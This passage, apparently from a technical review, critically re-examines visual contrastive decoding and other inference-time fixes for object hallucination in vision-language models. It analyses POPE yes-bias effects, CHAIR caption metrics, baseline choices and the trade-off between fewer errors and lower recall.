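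The same formula can behave quite differently on a yes/no question. Let *m* be the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" with the clear image, and *m*′ the log-odds with the noisy one. VCD changes *m* to

*m* + α(*m* − *m*′)

It therefore favors "Yes" whenever noise makes "Yes" less likely. Suppose a model asked whether a picture shows a chair says "Yes" with probability 0.40, and noise lowers this to 0.20. The weights are 0.16/0.20 = 0.80 for "Yes" and 0.36/0.80 = 0.45 for "No", so "Yes" rises to 64% and becomes the preferred answer whether or not there is a chair.

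A plausibility constraint, also used in the original contrastive decoding, removes any token whose probability with the original image is less than β times that of the top token. β is usually 0.1.

Three related methods change how the second, weaker run is produced:

- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is a "confused objects detector".
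- Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention in an early layer.
- Attentional vision calibration (AvisC) keeps only the parts that received unusually high attention and blanks out the rest.

### What the constraint does to sampling

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined what the constraint does without any contrast. In their example, LLaVA-v1.5-7B is asked "Is there a cell phone in the image?" about a picture with no phone, and it assigns a probability of 8.8% to "Yes" and 91.2% to "No". Greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling answers "Yes" 8.8% of the time. The constraint's cut-off is 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%, so it removes "Yes" and sampling can only answer "No". This eliminates the error without improving the model's image recognition.

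This example falls just below the cut-off. With two possible answers, the constraint removes the less probable one if its probability *p* is less than β(1 − *p*), or equivalently β/(1 + β), which is 9.1% here. If "Yes" had a probability of 10%, it would stay, and sampling would still choose it 10% of the time.

In Yin and colleagues' tables, adding the constraint at β = 0.1 moved sampling scores only part of the way to greedy decoding scores, although they describe it as reducing sampling to greedy search. On POPE's random split with COCO photographs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with sampling plus the constraint, and 87.1% with greedy decoding. The constraint closed about half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on all three COCO splits, and 19 to 29% of it on images from GQA, another of POPE's three sources.

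The contrast can also make sampling behave more like greedy decoding. If the noisy run gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability, *m*′ is zero and VCD doubles *m*, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. In the cell phone example, this alone would cut the chance of a wrong "Yes" from 8.8% to 0.9%. Testing only the constraint therefore misses part of how VCD reduces sampling noise.

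### The original gain under five baselines

Leng and colleagues used direct sampling as their main baseline and said so. In their supplement, they compare five decoding strategies, each with and without VCD, on POPE's random split with LLaVA-1.5. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Decoding strategy | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 88.5 | +1.4 |
| Top-k, temperature 0.7 | 85.2 | 87.9 | +2.8 |
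| Top-p | 84.9 | 87.8 | +2.9 |
| Top-k | 83.0 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
| Top-k, temperature 1.5 | 79.3 | 87.0 | +7.7 |

Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, here 50. Scores differ by 1.5 points with VCD and by 7.8 points without it. The gain therefore depends mostly on how much sampling noise lowers the baseline score.

The supplement also reports results for different values of the two settings on MME, a yes/no test of perception. Sampling without VCD scored 565 on the hallucination questions. Strengthening the constraint from β = 0 to 0.5 raised VCD's score from 577 to 635. The score stayed between 578 and 592 as the contrast strength went from 0.25 to 1, with standard deviations of up to 36 across runs. Without the constraint, VCD had no clear advantage over sampling without VCD on these questions.

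The gain of up to 7.4 F1 points cited in the paper's introduction comes from Qwen-VL on GQA's popular split. It is the largest of 27 comparisons, whose median gain is 3.5 points. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points in the same comparison. When Yin and colleagues ran VCD on that split, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, from 76.8% to 78.2%, though they may have used a different version of the model (their table labels it Qwen-VL-Chat). Their gains for LLaVA-v1.5-7B with sampling were closer to the published ones, within 1.4 points on all nine subsets.

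### More "Yes" answers

When Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding, VCD mainly changed answers from "No" to "Yes". POPE is half present and half absent objects, so the share of "Yes" answers (*Y*) and the accuracy (*A*) are enough to separate two quantities:

share of present objects found = *Y* + *A* − 50%

share of absent objects affirmed = *Y* − *A* + 50%

The second is the object hallucination rate in the plainest sense. The table applies these formulas to LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding, in percent.

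| Subset | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects found | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| COCO, adversarial | Greedy | 83.6 | 42.6 | 76.2 | 9.0 |
| COCO, adversarial | VCD | 81.9 | 53.1 | 85.0 | 21.2 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

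With visual contrastive decoding (VCD), accuracy on the COCO random split rose by 1.5 points while the hallucination rate nearly quadrupled. The model had answered "Yes" too rarely without VCD, so more of the added "Yes" answers were right than wrong. On the GQA adversarial split, the model already answered "Yes" too often, and VCD made the imbalance worse.

The original VCD paper contains the same pattern. For LLaVA-1.5 on the COCO adversarial split, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, but the precision and recall imply that the model also said "Yes" to more of the absent objects, 21.5% compared with 14.8% before. InstructBLIP, another image-reading model, is an exception. On the same split, it said "Yes" to fewer of the absent objects, 20.3% compared with 27.3%, and found about as many of the present ones. Those runs used sampling, so some of the improvement may come from reduced noise, but a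 shift toward "Yes" can't explain it. Yin and colleagues did not test InstructBLIP.

Noise mostly made LLaVA overlook objects, contrary to VCD's assumption that it increases hallucination. On the COCO random split, LLaVA with noisy images found only 54.9% of the present objects and wrongly reported 1.5% of the absent ones as present, slightly fewer than with clear images. In another example, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture, and its count fell to three, two and then zero as the team added noise, but VCD still answered four.

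(One printed result for SID's weaker run must be wrong. A model that says "Yes" to 23.6% of balanced questions can't be right on more than 73.6% of them, but the table gives its accuracy as 79.0%.)

To test whether a push toward "Yes" is enough to produce gains, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. Over three models and three COCO splits with greedy decoding, the average gains were 1.1 points for the sham prompt and 1.6 for the sham output rule, compared with 0.8 for VCD and −0.4 for SID. Where the model already said "Yes" too often, the output rule also lowered scores. On the GQA adversarial split, LLaVA-v1.5-7B lost 4.5 points with the output rule and 2.9 with VCD.

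A gain in POPE accuracy is thus weak evidence that a method improves the model's use of the image. The sham results don't prove that VCD works the same way as the shams, because two methods can reach similar scores by changing different answers. Errors in POPE's labels probably inflate VCD's gain further, because most of the errors Neuhaus and Hein found favor the answer "Yes".

### A specification curve from published tables

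VCD can produce a gain or a loss on the same model and subset, depending on the decoding strategy. On the GQA adversarial split, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 75.1% with sampling and 76.4% with sampling plus VCD, a gain of 1.3 points. With greedy decoding it scored 80.9%, and adding VCD lowered this to 78.0%, a loss of 2.9 points. Carelessly comparing across decoding strategies could widen the range, from a 4.5-point loss for sampled VCD against the greedy baseline to a 2.9-point gain for greedy VCD against the sampling baseline.

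Yin and colleagues' main tables contain 18 comparisons of this kind for VCD, nine on COCO with greedy decoding and nine on GQA with sampling. The last column of the table subtracts the gain that the constraint alone produces. All figures are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Split and model | COCO, greedy | GQA, sampling | GQA, minus constraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, LLaVA 7B | +1.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
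| Random, LLaVA 13B | +2.5 | +2.1 | +0.6 |
| Random, Qwen-VL | +1.8 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| Popular, LLaVA 7B | +0.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Popular, LLaVA 13B | +1.3 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Popular, Qwen-VL | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Adversarial, LLaVA 7B | −1.7 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Adversarial, LLaVA 13B | −0.5 | +2.1 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial, Qwen-VL | +0.5 | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| Mean | +0.8 | +2.0 | +0.6 |

The constraint alone accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.0 points on GQA. The remaining 0.6 could come from the shift toward "Yes", the lower effective temperature, or better use of the image. Yin and colleagues put the constraint's effect at about 2.5%, but the gains in their table are 1.2 to 1.6 points.

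The two groups differ in both dataset and baseline, so the table can't show which one explains the difference between 0.8 and 2.0. For the two LLaVA models, the paper's appendix adds sampling results on COCO, greedy results on GQA, and both on A-OKVQA, POPE's third source. With the main tables, this gives 36 specifications (two models, three datasets, three splits and two decoding methods). The next table shows the mean gain in each group.

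| Comparison | COCO | A-OKVQA | GQA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD against greedy baseline | +0.6 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| VCD against sampling baseline | +2.9 | +1.3 | +2.0 | +2.1 |
| VCD against sampling with constraint | +1.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

Switching baselines on the same dataset changes the average gain by 3.0 points. The difference looks much smaller in the main tables because they pair the less favorable baseline with the dataset on which VCD does best.

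The 36 gains range from −3.3 to +4.2, with a median of 1.15. Of these, 21 are positive, 14 are negative and one is zero. The table sorts the gains by size, divides them into thirds and counts the specifications in each third that used each option.

| Part of the curve | Range of gains | Greedy / sampling | COCO / A-OKVQA / GQA | Random / popular / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 12 | −3.3 to −0.9 | 12 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 5 | 4 / 3 / 5 |
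| Middle 12 | −0.7 to +1.5 | 5 / 7 | 5 / 4 / 3 | 2 / 5 / 5 |
| Highest 12 | +1.8 to +4.2 | 1 / 11 | 6 / 2 / 4 | 6 / 4 / 2 |

All 14 losses come from greedy decoding. The decoding method accounts for 57% of the variance in the gains (η²), the dataset for 18%, the split for 9% and the model's size for 5%, with the rest due to interactions.

For LLaVA-v1.5-7B alone, the median of the 18 re-tested gains is 0.65 points. The median gain that Leng and colleagues reported for this model over the same nine subsets was 2.6, so the inflation is about 1.9 points. If sampling is excluded as an indefensible way to answer yes/no questions, the median of the nine remaining specifications is −1.7 and the inflation rises to 4.3. Yin and colleagues reject sampling here because it adds random errors to a question with one right answer. Many deployed systems do sample, which is a reason to include it, but a developer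 who cared about errors on such questions could switch to greedy decoding.

This curve is partial because it leaves out the prompt, the strength of the contrast and the corrected labels, and every figure comes from one team's implementation. Each specification covers 3,000 questions. At about 85% accuracy, the rule of thumb introduced earlier gives a standard error of 0.65 points, so a single gain of less than about 1.3 points could be due to chance. The 36 results also share images and questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

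In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with beam search as the baseline. With LLaVA-1.5, VCD, SID and ICD all scored below beam search on all three POPE splits, by margins ranging from 0.8 points for ICD on the random split to 8.9 points for SID on the adversarial split.

Zhao and colleagues propose SAFE, which compares the model's output with its output when it receives no image information. SAFE beat beam search by 2.3 points on the random split and 1.2 on the popular split, but lost by 1.0 on the adversarial split. Beam search had higher precision on all three, although Zhao and colleagues credit SAFE with the highest precision on the first two. On the adversarial split, the share of absent objects that the model said were present rose from 8.9% with beam search to 16.8% with SAFE, so SAFE also appears to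 shift answers toward "Yes".

### A single constant and random noise as controls

Bendre and colleagues tested whether the contrast changes when the model hallucinates. They ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 COCO questions and selected its "Yes" answers, of which 257 were about absent objects and 3,453 about present ones. A useful correction would make "Yes" less likely for absent objects without changing it for present ones.

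They read the model's tentative answer at every layer, much as DoLa does, for both the normal run and the weaker run. At each layer, they then subtracted one run's log-odds from the other's. The difference is the adjustment that contrastive decoding would add at that layer.

By layer 8, simple classifiers could detect from the model's internal state whether the object was present, and by layer 12, whether the model was hallucinating. VCD's push stayed near zero through those layers, peaked at layer 19, and had mostly faded by the output. The final push was toward "Yes" on 96.5% of the hallucinated answers.

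The team measured selectivity as the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a stronger push away from "Yes" than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means the push is unrelated to hallucination. VCD scored 0.523, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5, while ICD scored 0.639 and SID 0.691. An artificial correction designed to be selective scored about 0.89, so the test can detect selectivity.

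Bendre and colleagues conclude that none of the methods separates hallucinations from correct answers. This is well supported for VCD but too strong for SID. SID raised the log-odds of "Yes" by an average of 3.11 for correct answers and 1.61 for hallucinated ones, and its confidence interval excludes 0.5. Both shifts are in the wrong direction for reducing hallucination, but the difference between them carries some information about which answers are hallucinated. The test also leaves out every question the model first answered "No", where most of VCD's changes occur.

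For their second control, they replaced the contrast with a single constant added to the log-odds of "Yes" on all 9,000 questions. The best constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.9% for SID and 85.0% for both VCD and ICD. The team chose and scored this constant on the same questions, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions leaves little room for overfitting.

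In a variant of this control that needs no tuning, the team replaced each method's pushes with that method's average push, which keeps the overall shift toward "Yes" or "No" but removes any difference between questions. VCD's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% and SID's from 85.9% to 86.4%, while ICD's fell by 0.1 points, so the variation between questions made VCD's and SID's answers worse. Keeping the variation and removing the average would show whether SID's selectivity helps at all.

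For captions, Bendre and colleagues used CHAIR's per-sentence score (the percentage of captions with an invented object, so lower is better).

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

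Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The constraint alone closed 54% of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on LLaVA and more than 90% on the two newer models. The constrained text was still far from identical to greedy text. On a set of open-ended questions, the vocabulary overlap between LLaVA's constrained and greedy answers was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.34 with no constraint. Removing the least probable tokens seems to prevent many invented objects even when the wording varies.

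The team then kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. With noise matched to VCD, LLaVA scored 51.4, better than the 57.2 it scored with VCD itself (lower is better). With noise matched to SID, it scored 51.5, about the same as the 51.8 with SID. Random numbers contain no information about the image, so neither contrast added anything measurable to the constraint. The VCD-matched noise also scored 2.0 points better than the constraint alone. Noise has no obvious way to help, so the difference suggests how far such scores can move by chance.

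Bendre and colleagues also report that all three methods raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them. But that count covers only words the model wrote, and a word is more likely to appear if its score was raised. They repeated the count for the ten most probable tokens at each step, which largely avoids this bias. In this second count, SID raised the scores of real objects more often than those of hallucinated ones on all three models, by 6 to 20 percentage points. This fits its result on the yes/no questions and is further evidence that its signal is weak rather than absent.

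### AvisC and the CONCOR benchmark

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AvisC, which the Yin and Bendre teams did not. The *CONCOR* results are more favorable to contrastive decoding. The table shows its POPE results with sampling, alongside rates calculated from Bendre and colleagues' greedy results. Both sets of results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 COCO questions from the three splits.

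| Method | Decoding | Accuracy | Present objects found | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sampling | 83.1 | 74.4 | 8.1 |
| VCD | Sampling | 83.1 | 76.6 | 10.4 |
| SID | Sampling | 84.7 | 78.3 | 8.9 |
| ICD | Sampling | 82.9 | 72.9 | 7.0 |
| AvisC | Sampling | 84.5 | 76.0 | 7.0 |
| Baseline | Greedy | 85.5 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| VCD | Greedy | 85.0 | 83.2 | 13.2 |
| SID | Greedy | 85.9 | 80.2 | 8.4 |
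| ICD | Greedy | 85.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |

With sampling, VCD and SID again shifted answers toward "Yes". AvisC improved on both present and absent objects, which a shift toward one answer cannot do. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that AvisC actually suppresses hallucinations, and note that SID would rank above AvisC on overall accuracy.

However, less sampling noise would also improve both columns. Plain greedy decoding found slightly more of the present objects than AvisC did (76.7% against 76.0%) and wrongly reported fewer of the absent ones (5.7% against 7.0%). The comparison is rough because the two teams' prompts may differ, but in these figures AvisC's gain is no larger than the gain from turning sampling off. Testing AvisC with greedy decoding would show whether it does more than reduce sampling noise.

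CONCOR's own test avoids the yes/no format. It asks the model to pick the one visible object from five, for 2,000 images, and records the logits before any constraint or sampling. For a true object *g* and a false one *h*, the benchmark calculates

margin change = [ℓ(*g*) − ℓ′(*g*)] − [ℓ(*h*) − ℓ′(*h*)]

A positive value means the contrast favors the true object. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The accuracy columns come from sampled answers, and the baseline scored 71.1%.

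| Method | Mean margin change | Questions with a positive change | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | +0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | +1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | +3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's contrast favored the false objects on most questions, and tripling its strength made the answers worse. This agrees with what Bendre and colleagues found using a different method. AvisC had the largest average margin change with all four models tested and with images from two other collections.

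However, this measure can be positive even when the weaker run provides no information. If that run scores *g* and *h* equally, so that ℓ′(*g*) = ℓ′(*h*), the margin change is ℓ(*g*) − ℓ(*h*), which is the margin the model already had. The change would therefore be positive on every question where the model already scored the true object higher. Such a run would also raise sampled accuracy by sharpening the model's output distribution, and a larger α would raise it further.

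AvisC's and ICD's results fit a real correction and a merely more decisive model equally well. AvisC changed 255 wrong answers to right and 15 right answers to wrong, but the answers were sampled, so the model may have already preferred the right option on some of those 255 questions. Scoring the same questions with greedy decoding would distinguish the two explanations, because making a model more decisive can't change its first choice.

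AvisC's advantage also did not extend to captions. On AMBER, a captioning benchmark, 48.0% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucination with AvisC, compared with 46.4% for the baseline, 40.2% with ICD and 39.0% with SID. Chen and colleagues attribute part of AvisC's result to the effect of a caption's opening on the text that follows. When the ordinary model finished a caption that AvisC had started, the hallucination rate in the rest was 2.0 points higher than after an ordinary opening.

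ICD's results show that implementations of the same method can behave differently. In the table above, ICD made the model answer "Yes" slightly less often with either kind of decoding. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the same model affirmed 34.9% of the absent objects on the adversarial split with ICD, compared with 8.9% with beam search. A re-test should therefore vary the implementation as well.

### Why one CHAIR baseline is 21.6 and another 50.0

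Yin and colleagues also tested captions. Their greedy baseline has a per-sentence CHAIR score of 21.6, less than half the 50.0 that Bendre and colleagues report for greedy decoding with LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Bendre and colleagues used 500 COCO images, the prompt "Describe this image in detail." and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Yin and colleagues do not state the model, prompt or token limit for their caption results, so the cause of the difference has to be inferred.

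A difference in models could explain the whole gap. Under Bendre and colleagues' settings, Qwen2.5-VL scored 22.8 per sentence and 7.3 per object, close to Yin and colleagues' 21.6 and 7.2. But in their other experiments, Yin and colleagues name only LLaVA-v1.5 and the older Qwen-VL.

Caption length is another likely cause. *Cross Modal Attention Calibration* (2026) describes the token limit as critical in CHAIR comparisons, and *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) links longer answers to more hallucination. The two CHAIR scores give a rough estimate of how many objects each caption mentions. If each mention is invented with probability *q*, independently of the others, a caption with *n* mentions contains at least one invented object with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Under this assumption, Yin and colleagues' figures imply about 3.3 mentions per caption,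 and Bendre and colleagues' about 4.6.

Fewer mentions can't explain the whole difference. At Bendre and colleagues' per-object rate of 13.9%, captions with 3.3 mentions would still score about 39, so the error rate per mention must also have been lower. A short token limit would lower it if it cut captions off before the part where most errors occur.

The prompt may also affect scores. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA continue 120 captions after either a neutral passage or one full of adjectives and colors. Neither passage named any new object, and they trimmed each pair of continuations to the same length. The per-sentence score was 20.0 after the neutral passage and 31.7 after the descriptive one, while the per-object score barely changed (23.7 and 24.1). The descriptive passage led the model to mention more objects (195 compared with 135), so more captions contained at least one mistake.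 A prompt that asks for detail could have a similar effect.

A short token limit is the most plausible explanation if Yin and colleagues used LLaVA, but only a re-run under both sets of conditions could confirm it. The conditions also affect how large a method's gain can appear. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding improved the score by 1.6 points in Yin and colleagues' test and by 7.4 in Bendre and colleagues'. A method that only reduced sampling noise could therefore show a gain more than four times as large under Bendre and colleagues' conditions. VCD showed no such benefit in either test. With sampling, it scored 2.6 points worse than its baseline in Yin and colleagues' test and 0.2 points better in Bendre and colleagues'. It did worse than plain greedy decoding in both.

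## Fixes that lower the error count by saying less

CHAIR counts the invented objects in a caption but not the real objects that the caption leaves out. A model can therefore improve its score by naming fewer objects, even if it gets no better at recognizing them.

Suppose a photograph shows ten objects, and its caption names ten, two of them invented. After a fix, the caption names only five, all of them real.

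| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named | 10 | 5 |
| Invented objects | 2 | 0 |
| Error rate (invented ÷ named) | 20% | 0% |
| Recall (real objects named ÷ objects present) | 80% | 50% |
| F1 | 80% | 67% |

A paper could report this as a 20-point gain or a 13-point loss, depending on whether it uses the error rate or F1.

CHAIR's per-sentence score improves even if a fix drops objects at random. If each mention has a 20% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a caption with ten mentions has an 89% chance of containing at least one invented object. With five mentions, the chance is 67%. Dropping mentions at random would leave the per-object error rate at 20%. A fix that mostly cuts the end of the caption could lower that rate too, because *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that objects named later in a caption are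 more often invented.

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 400 images with several token limits to measure the effect of caption length. Without any fix, lowering the limit from 128 tokens to 64 cut the per-sentence score from 51.3 to 28.0. This 23-point improvement is larger than the 14-point gain from their own method, which combines a trained adapter with a decoding penalty on object words.

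Sandhu and colleagues' method cut the average caption from 61 words to 30 and lowered recall from 78% to 70%. The recall figures and per-object error rates imply that F1 fell from about 81 to 79. Sandhu and colleagues discuss this trade-off openly. When both methods were limited to 64 tokens, theirs still scored better than the baseline (21.5 against 28.0), but its captions were still much shorter, at 28 words against 50.

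Shorter output can even have a higher density of errors despite containing fewer of them. In *EVA-Cap* (2026), a training experiment on video captions, rewarding precision made captions shorter and reduced the number of hallucinations. But the captions missed more events and had more hallucinations relative to their length.

### Six fixes on three models

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, by Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, tests how general this pattern is by running six inference-time fixes on three 7-billion-parameter models. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to the image, and CEI and AFTER edit its internal state. CAAC and CEI are Fazli's own methods. The team evaluated all six on CHAIR, AMBER and MMStar, which tests visual reasoning more broadly.

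Fixes that produced fewer errors also tended to name fewer real objects. On LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between the per-sentence CHAIR score and recall was 0.73. On AMBER, the correlation between the hallucination rate and coverage (the share of real objects mentioned) was 0.70.

Each correlation uses only seven points, the baseline and the six fixes on one model. The 95% intervals run from about −0.04 to 0.96 and from −0.11 to 0.95, so neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out VCD lowers the CHAIR correlation to 0.47, and leaving out AFTER lowers the AMBER correlation to the same value. The paper's full tables give correlations of 0.90 and 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.79 and 0.20 for InstructBLIP. All six correlations are positive, which supports the pattern, but they come from the same six fixes.

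The next table shows how each fix changed the per-sentence error score, recall and F1 on CHAIR, in points. A negative change in the error score is an improvement. The F1 changes are approximate because they combine a count of mentions with a count of distinct objects.

| Fix | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +9.6 / +5.2 / +2.8 | +7.2 / +0.4 / −0.4 | +8.4 / −0.9 / −1.0 |
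| M3ID | +7.8 / +0.5 / −0.8 | +9.6 / +2.6 / +0.9 | +19.0 / −1.7 / −3.4 |
| AGLA | −3.4 / −5.3 / −3.5 | +8.6 / −1.4 / −0.7 | +0.2 / −3.3 / −0.9 |
| CAAC | −3.0 / +0.1 / +0.2 | −8.4 / −5.2 / −1.7 | −12.2 / −2.9 / +0.2 |
| CEI | −2.4 / −0.2 / −0.4 | −15.6 / −11.0 / −4.3 | −20.4 / −6.5 / −0.7 |
| AFTER | −7.2 / −1.8 / −1.3 | −7.0 / −3.1 / +0.2 | −20.2 / −6.3 / −0.4 |

Errors fell in 10 of the 18 comparisons, and recall fell in nine of those ten. F1 rose in only three of the ten, by 0.2 points each time.

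On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination by only 3.0 and 2.4 points, measured on 500 images with a standard error of about 2 points. Fazli and colleagues note that both fixes kept recall on this model. On the other two models, both fixes reduced errors much more but lost between 2.9 and 11.0 points of recall.

VCD and M3ID had the opposite effect on both LLaVA models, producing more errors but also naming more of the real objects. On LLaVA-NeXT, VCD had both the worst per-sentence score and the best F1. On InstructBLIP, both fixes raised errors and lowered recall, so greater detail can't fully explain the extra errors. Differences in decoding may have contributed, because the baseline used greedy decoding while at least one fix (AGLA) kept its code's default of sampling on some models.

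In these results, saying less means naming fewer objects, which does not always mean using fewer words. On LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER produced the longest captions (an average of 216 tokens, compared with 173 for the baseline) but named fewer of the real objects. Comparing captions of equal length therefore does not fully solve the problem.

Overall accuracy on MMStar rose in 5 of the 18 comparisons and fell in 13, but only two changes were larger than two standard errors (about 2.4 points). Both were losses on InstructBLIP, 3.5 points with VCD and 3.7 with CEI. Scores on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the average change across all 18 was a loss of 1.5 points. Each category has only 250 questions, so many of the larger category-level changes could be due to chance.

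MMStar is also a weak test for these models, whose baselines scored 32 to 34% on its four-option questions, not far above guessing. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a model earns no credit for silence, so a lower score is not a direct result of saying less. The MMStar results are better evidence that the fixes don't improve vision in general than that they do general harm.

### Moving along a trade-off or improving it

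Declining to answer is a text model's equivalent of leaving out an object. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7%. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. In Sun's re-test of text contrastive decoding, truthfulness similarly rose as informativeness fell.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose that researchers plot this trade-off as a utility-error curve. Suppose a model gives each answer a confidence score and declines whenever the score is below a threshold. At each threshold, the researcher records two shares of all questions:

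utility = questions answered correctly ÷ all questions

error rate = questions answered wrongly ÷ all questions

Raising the threshold lowers both. How much utility the model loses depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with a confidence score whose AUROC was 0.71. Lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. A model that declined questions at random would lose 80% of its correct answers, and one with perfect confidence scores would lose none. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic question answering, about 28% of the correct answers were still lost.

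The error rate also depends on the denominator. At the 5% target, the simulated model answers about 36% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong.

A fix that makes the model more cautious may only move it along its existing trade-off between errors and utility. To show a real improvement, the fix must achieve higher utility than the baseline at the same error rate. The baseline therefore needs an adjustable setting, such as a confidence threshold or a token limit, so that researchers can match the two error rates. The correlations above can't provide this comparison. On InstructBLIP, AFTER lowered the error score by 20.2 points and recall by 6.3, but without the baseline's results at other settings, it is unclear whether shorter captions would have done as well.

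Some developers report results closer to this standard:

- *Attention Reallocation* (2025) compares its adjustable method with others twice, once at similar error rates and once at similar F1. On Qwen2-VL, it raised F1 from 77.1 to 78.3 while also lowering hallucination.
- *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) cuts all captions to their first 64 tokens. Its steering method still had substantially lower per-sentence error scores on four models, with no loss of F1.
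- *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* reports that its method significantly reduced CHAIR scores while maintaining recall.

These results suggest that a fix can do more than make a model cautious, though all three come from the methods' own developers. Recall can also fall while F1 stays nearly the same. In *Focus Matters* (2026), the per-object error rate fell from 13.3% to 9.6% and F1 barely changed (74.2 to 74.1). If that F1 is the usual combination of precision and recall, recall fell by about 2 points.

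### How much an error should cost

Whether a more cautious model is better depends on how harmful errors are compared with omissions. A penalty *k* makes this explicit:

score = share right − *k* × share wrong

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and a refusal scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, so the model should answer only if *p* is at least *k*/(*k* + 1).

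Ordinary accuracy sets *k* to 0, so guessing is always worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most influential benchmarks grade this way and so encourage bluffing. A very large *k* amounts to counting only errors, as CHAIR does.

If we count objects instead of shares, the long caption in the example scores 8 − 2*k* and the short one scores 5, so the long caption is better if *k* is below 1.5. When *k* is 1.5, the threshold for naming an object is 60%, which is also the share of real objects among the five that the fix removed (three real, two invented).

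*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) set *k* to 1 for a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of 36, because only three models had more right answers than wrong ones. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly. Refusing every question would bring that rate to zero.

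Current models still rank differently on the two measures. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for this benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, which means it declined or gave a partly correct answer on 92% of the questions it did not get right.

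Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) set *k* to 4 in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, so a model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. They compared three commercial systems that answer from supplied documents, including one from their own employer. Google's system was the most accurate (96.8%, against 94.8% for OpenAI's), but OpenAI's had the best penalized score for every *k* from 1 to 9. The penalized score also counts a right answer as an error if the documents do not contain it, which is a further judgment about what users want.

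A high penalty for wrong answers is reasonable if someone will act on an answer without checking it, for example when looking up a drug dose. That user may accept losing half of the correct answers to avoid most of the wrong ones. Someone who is brainstorming or can check answers quickly may prefer to get more correct answers, even if more wrong ones come with them. A fix that only moves a model along its curve can therefore still be useful, although it deserves less credit if a simple threshold would do the same.

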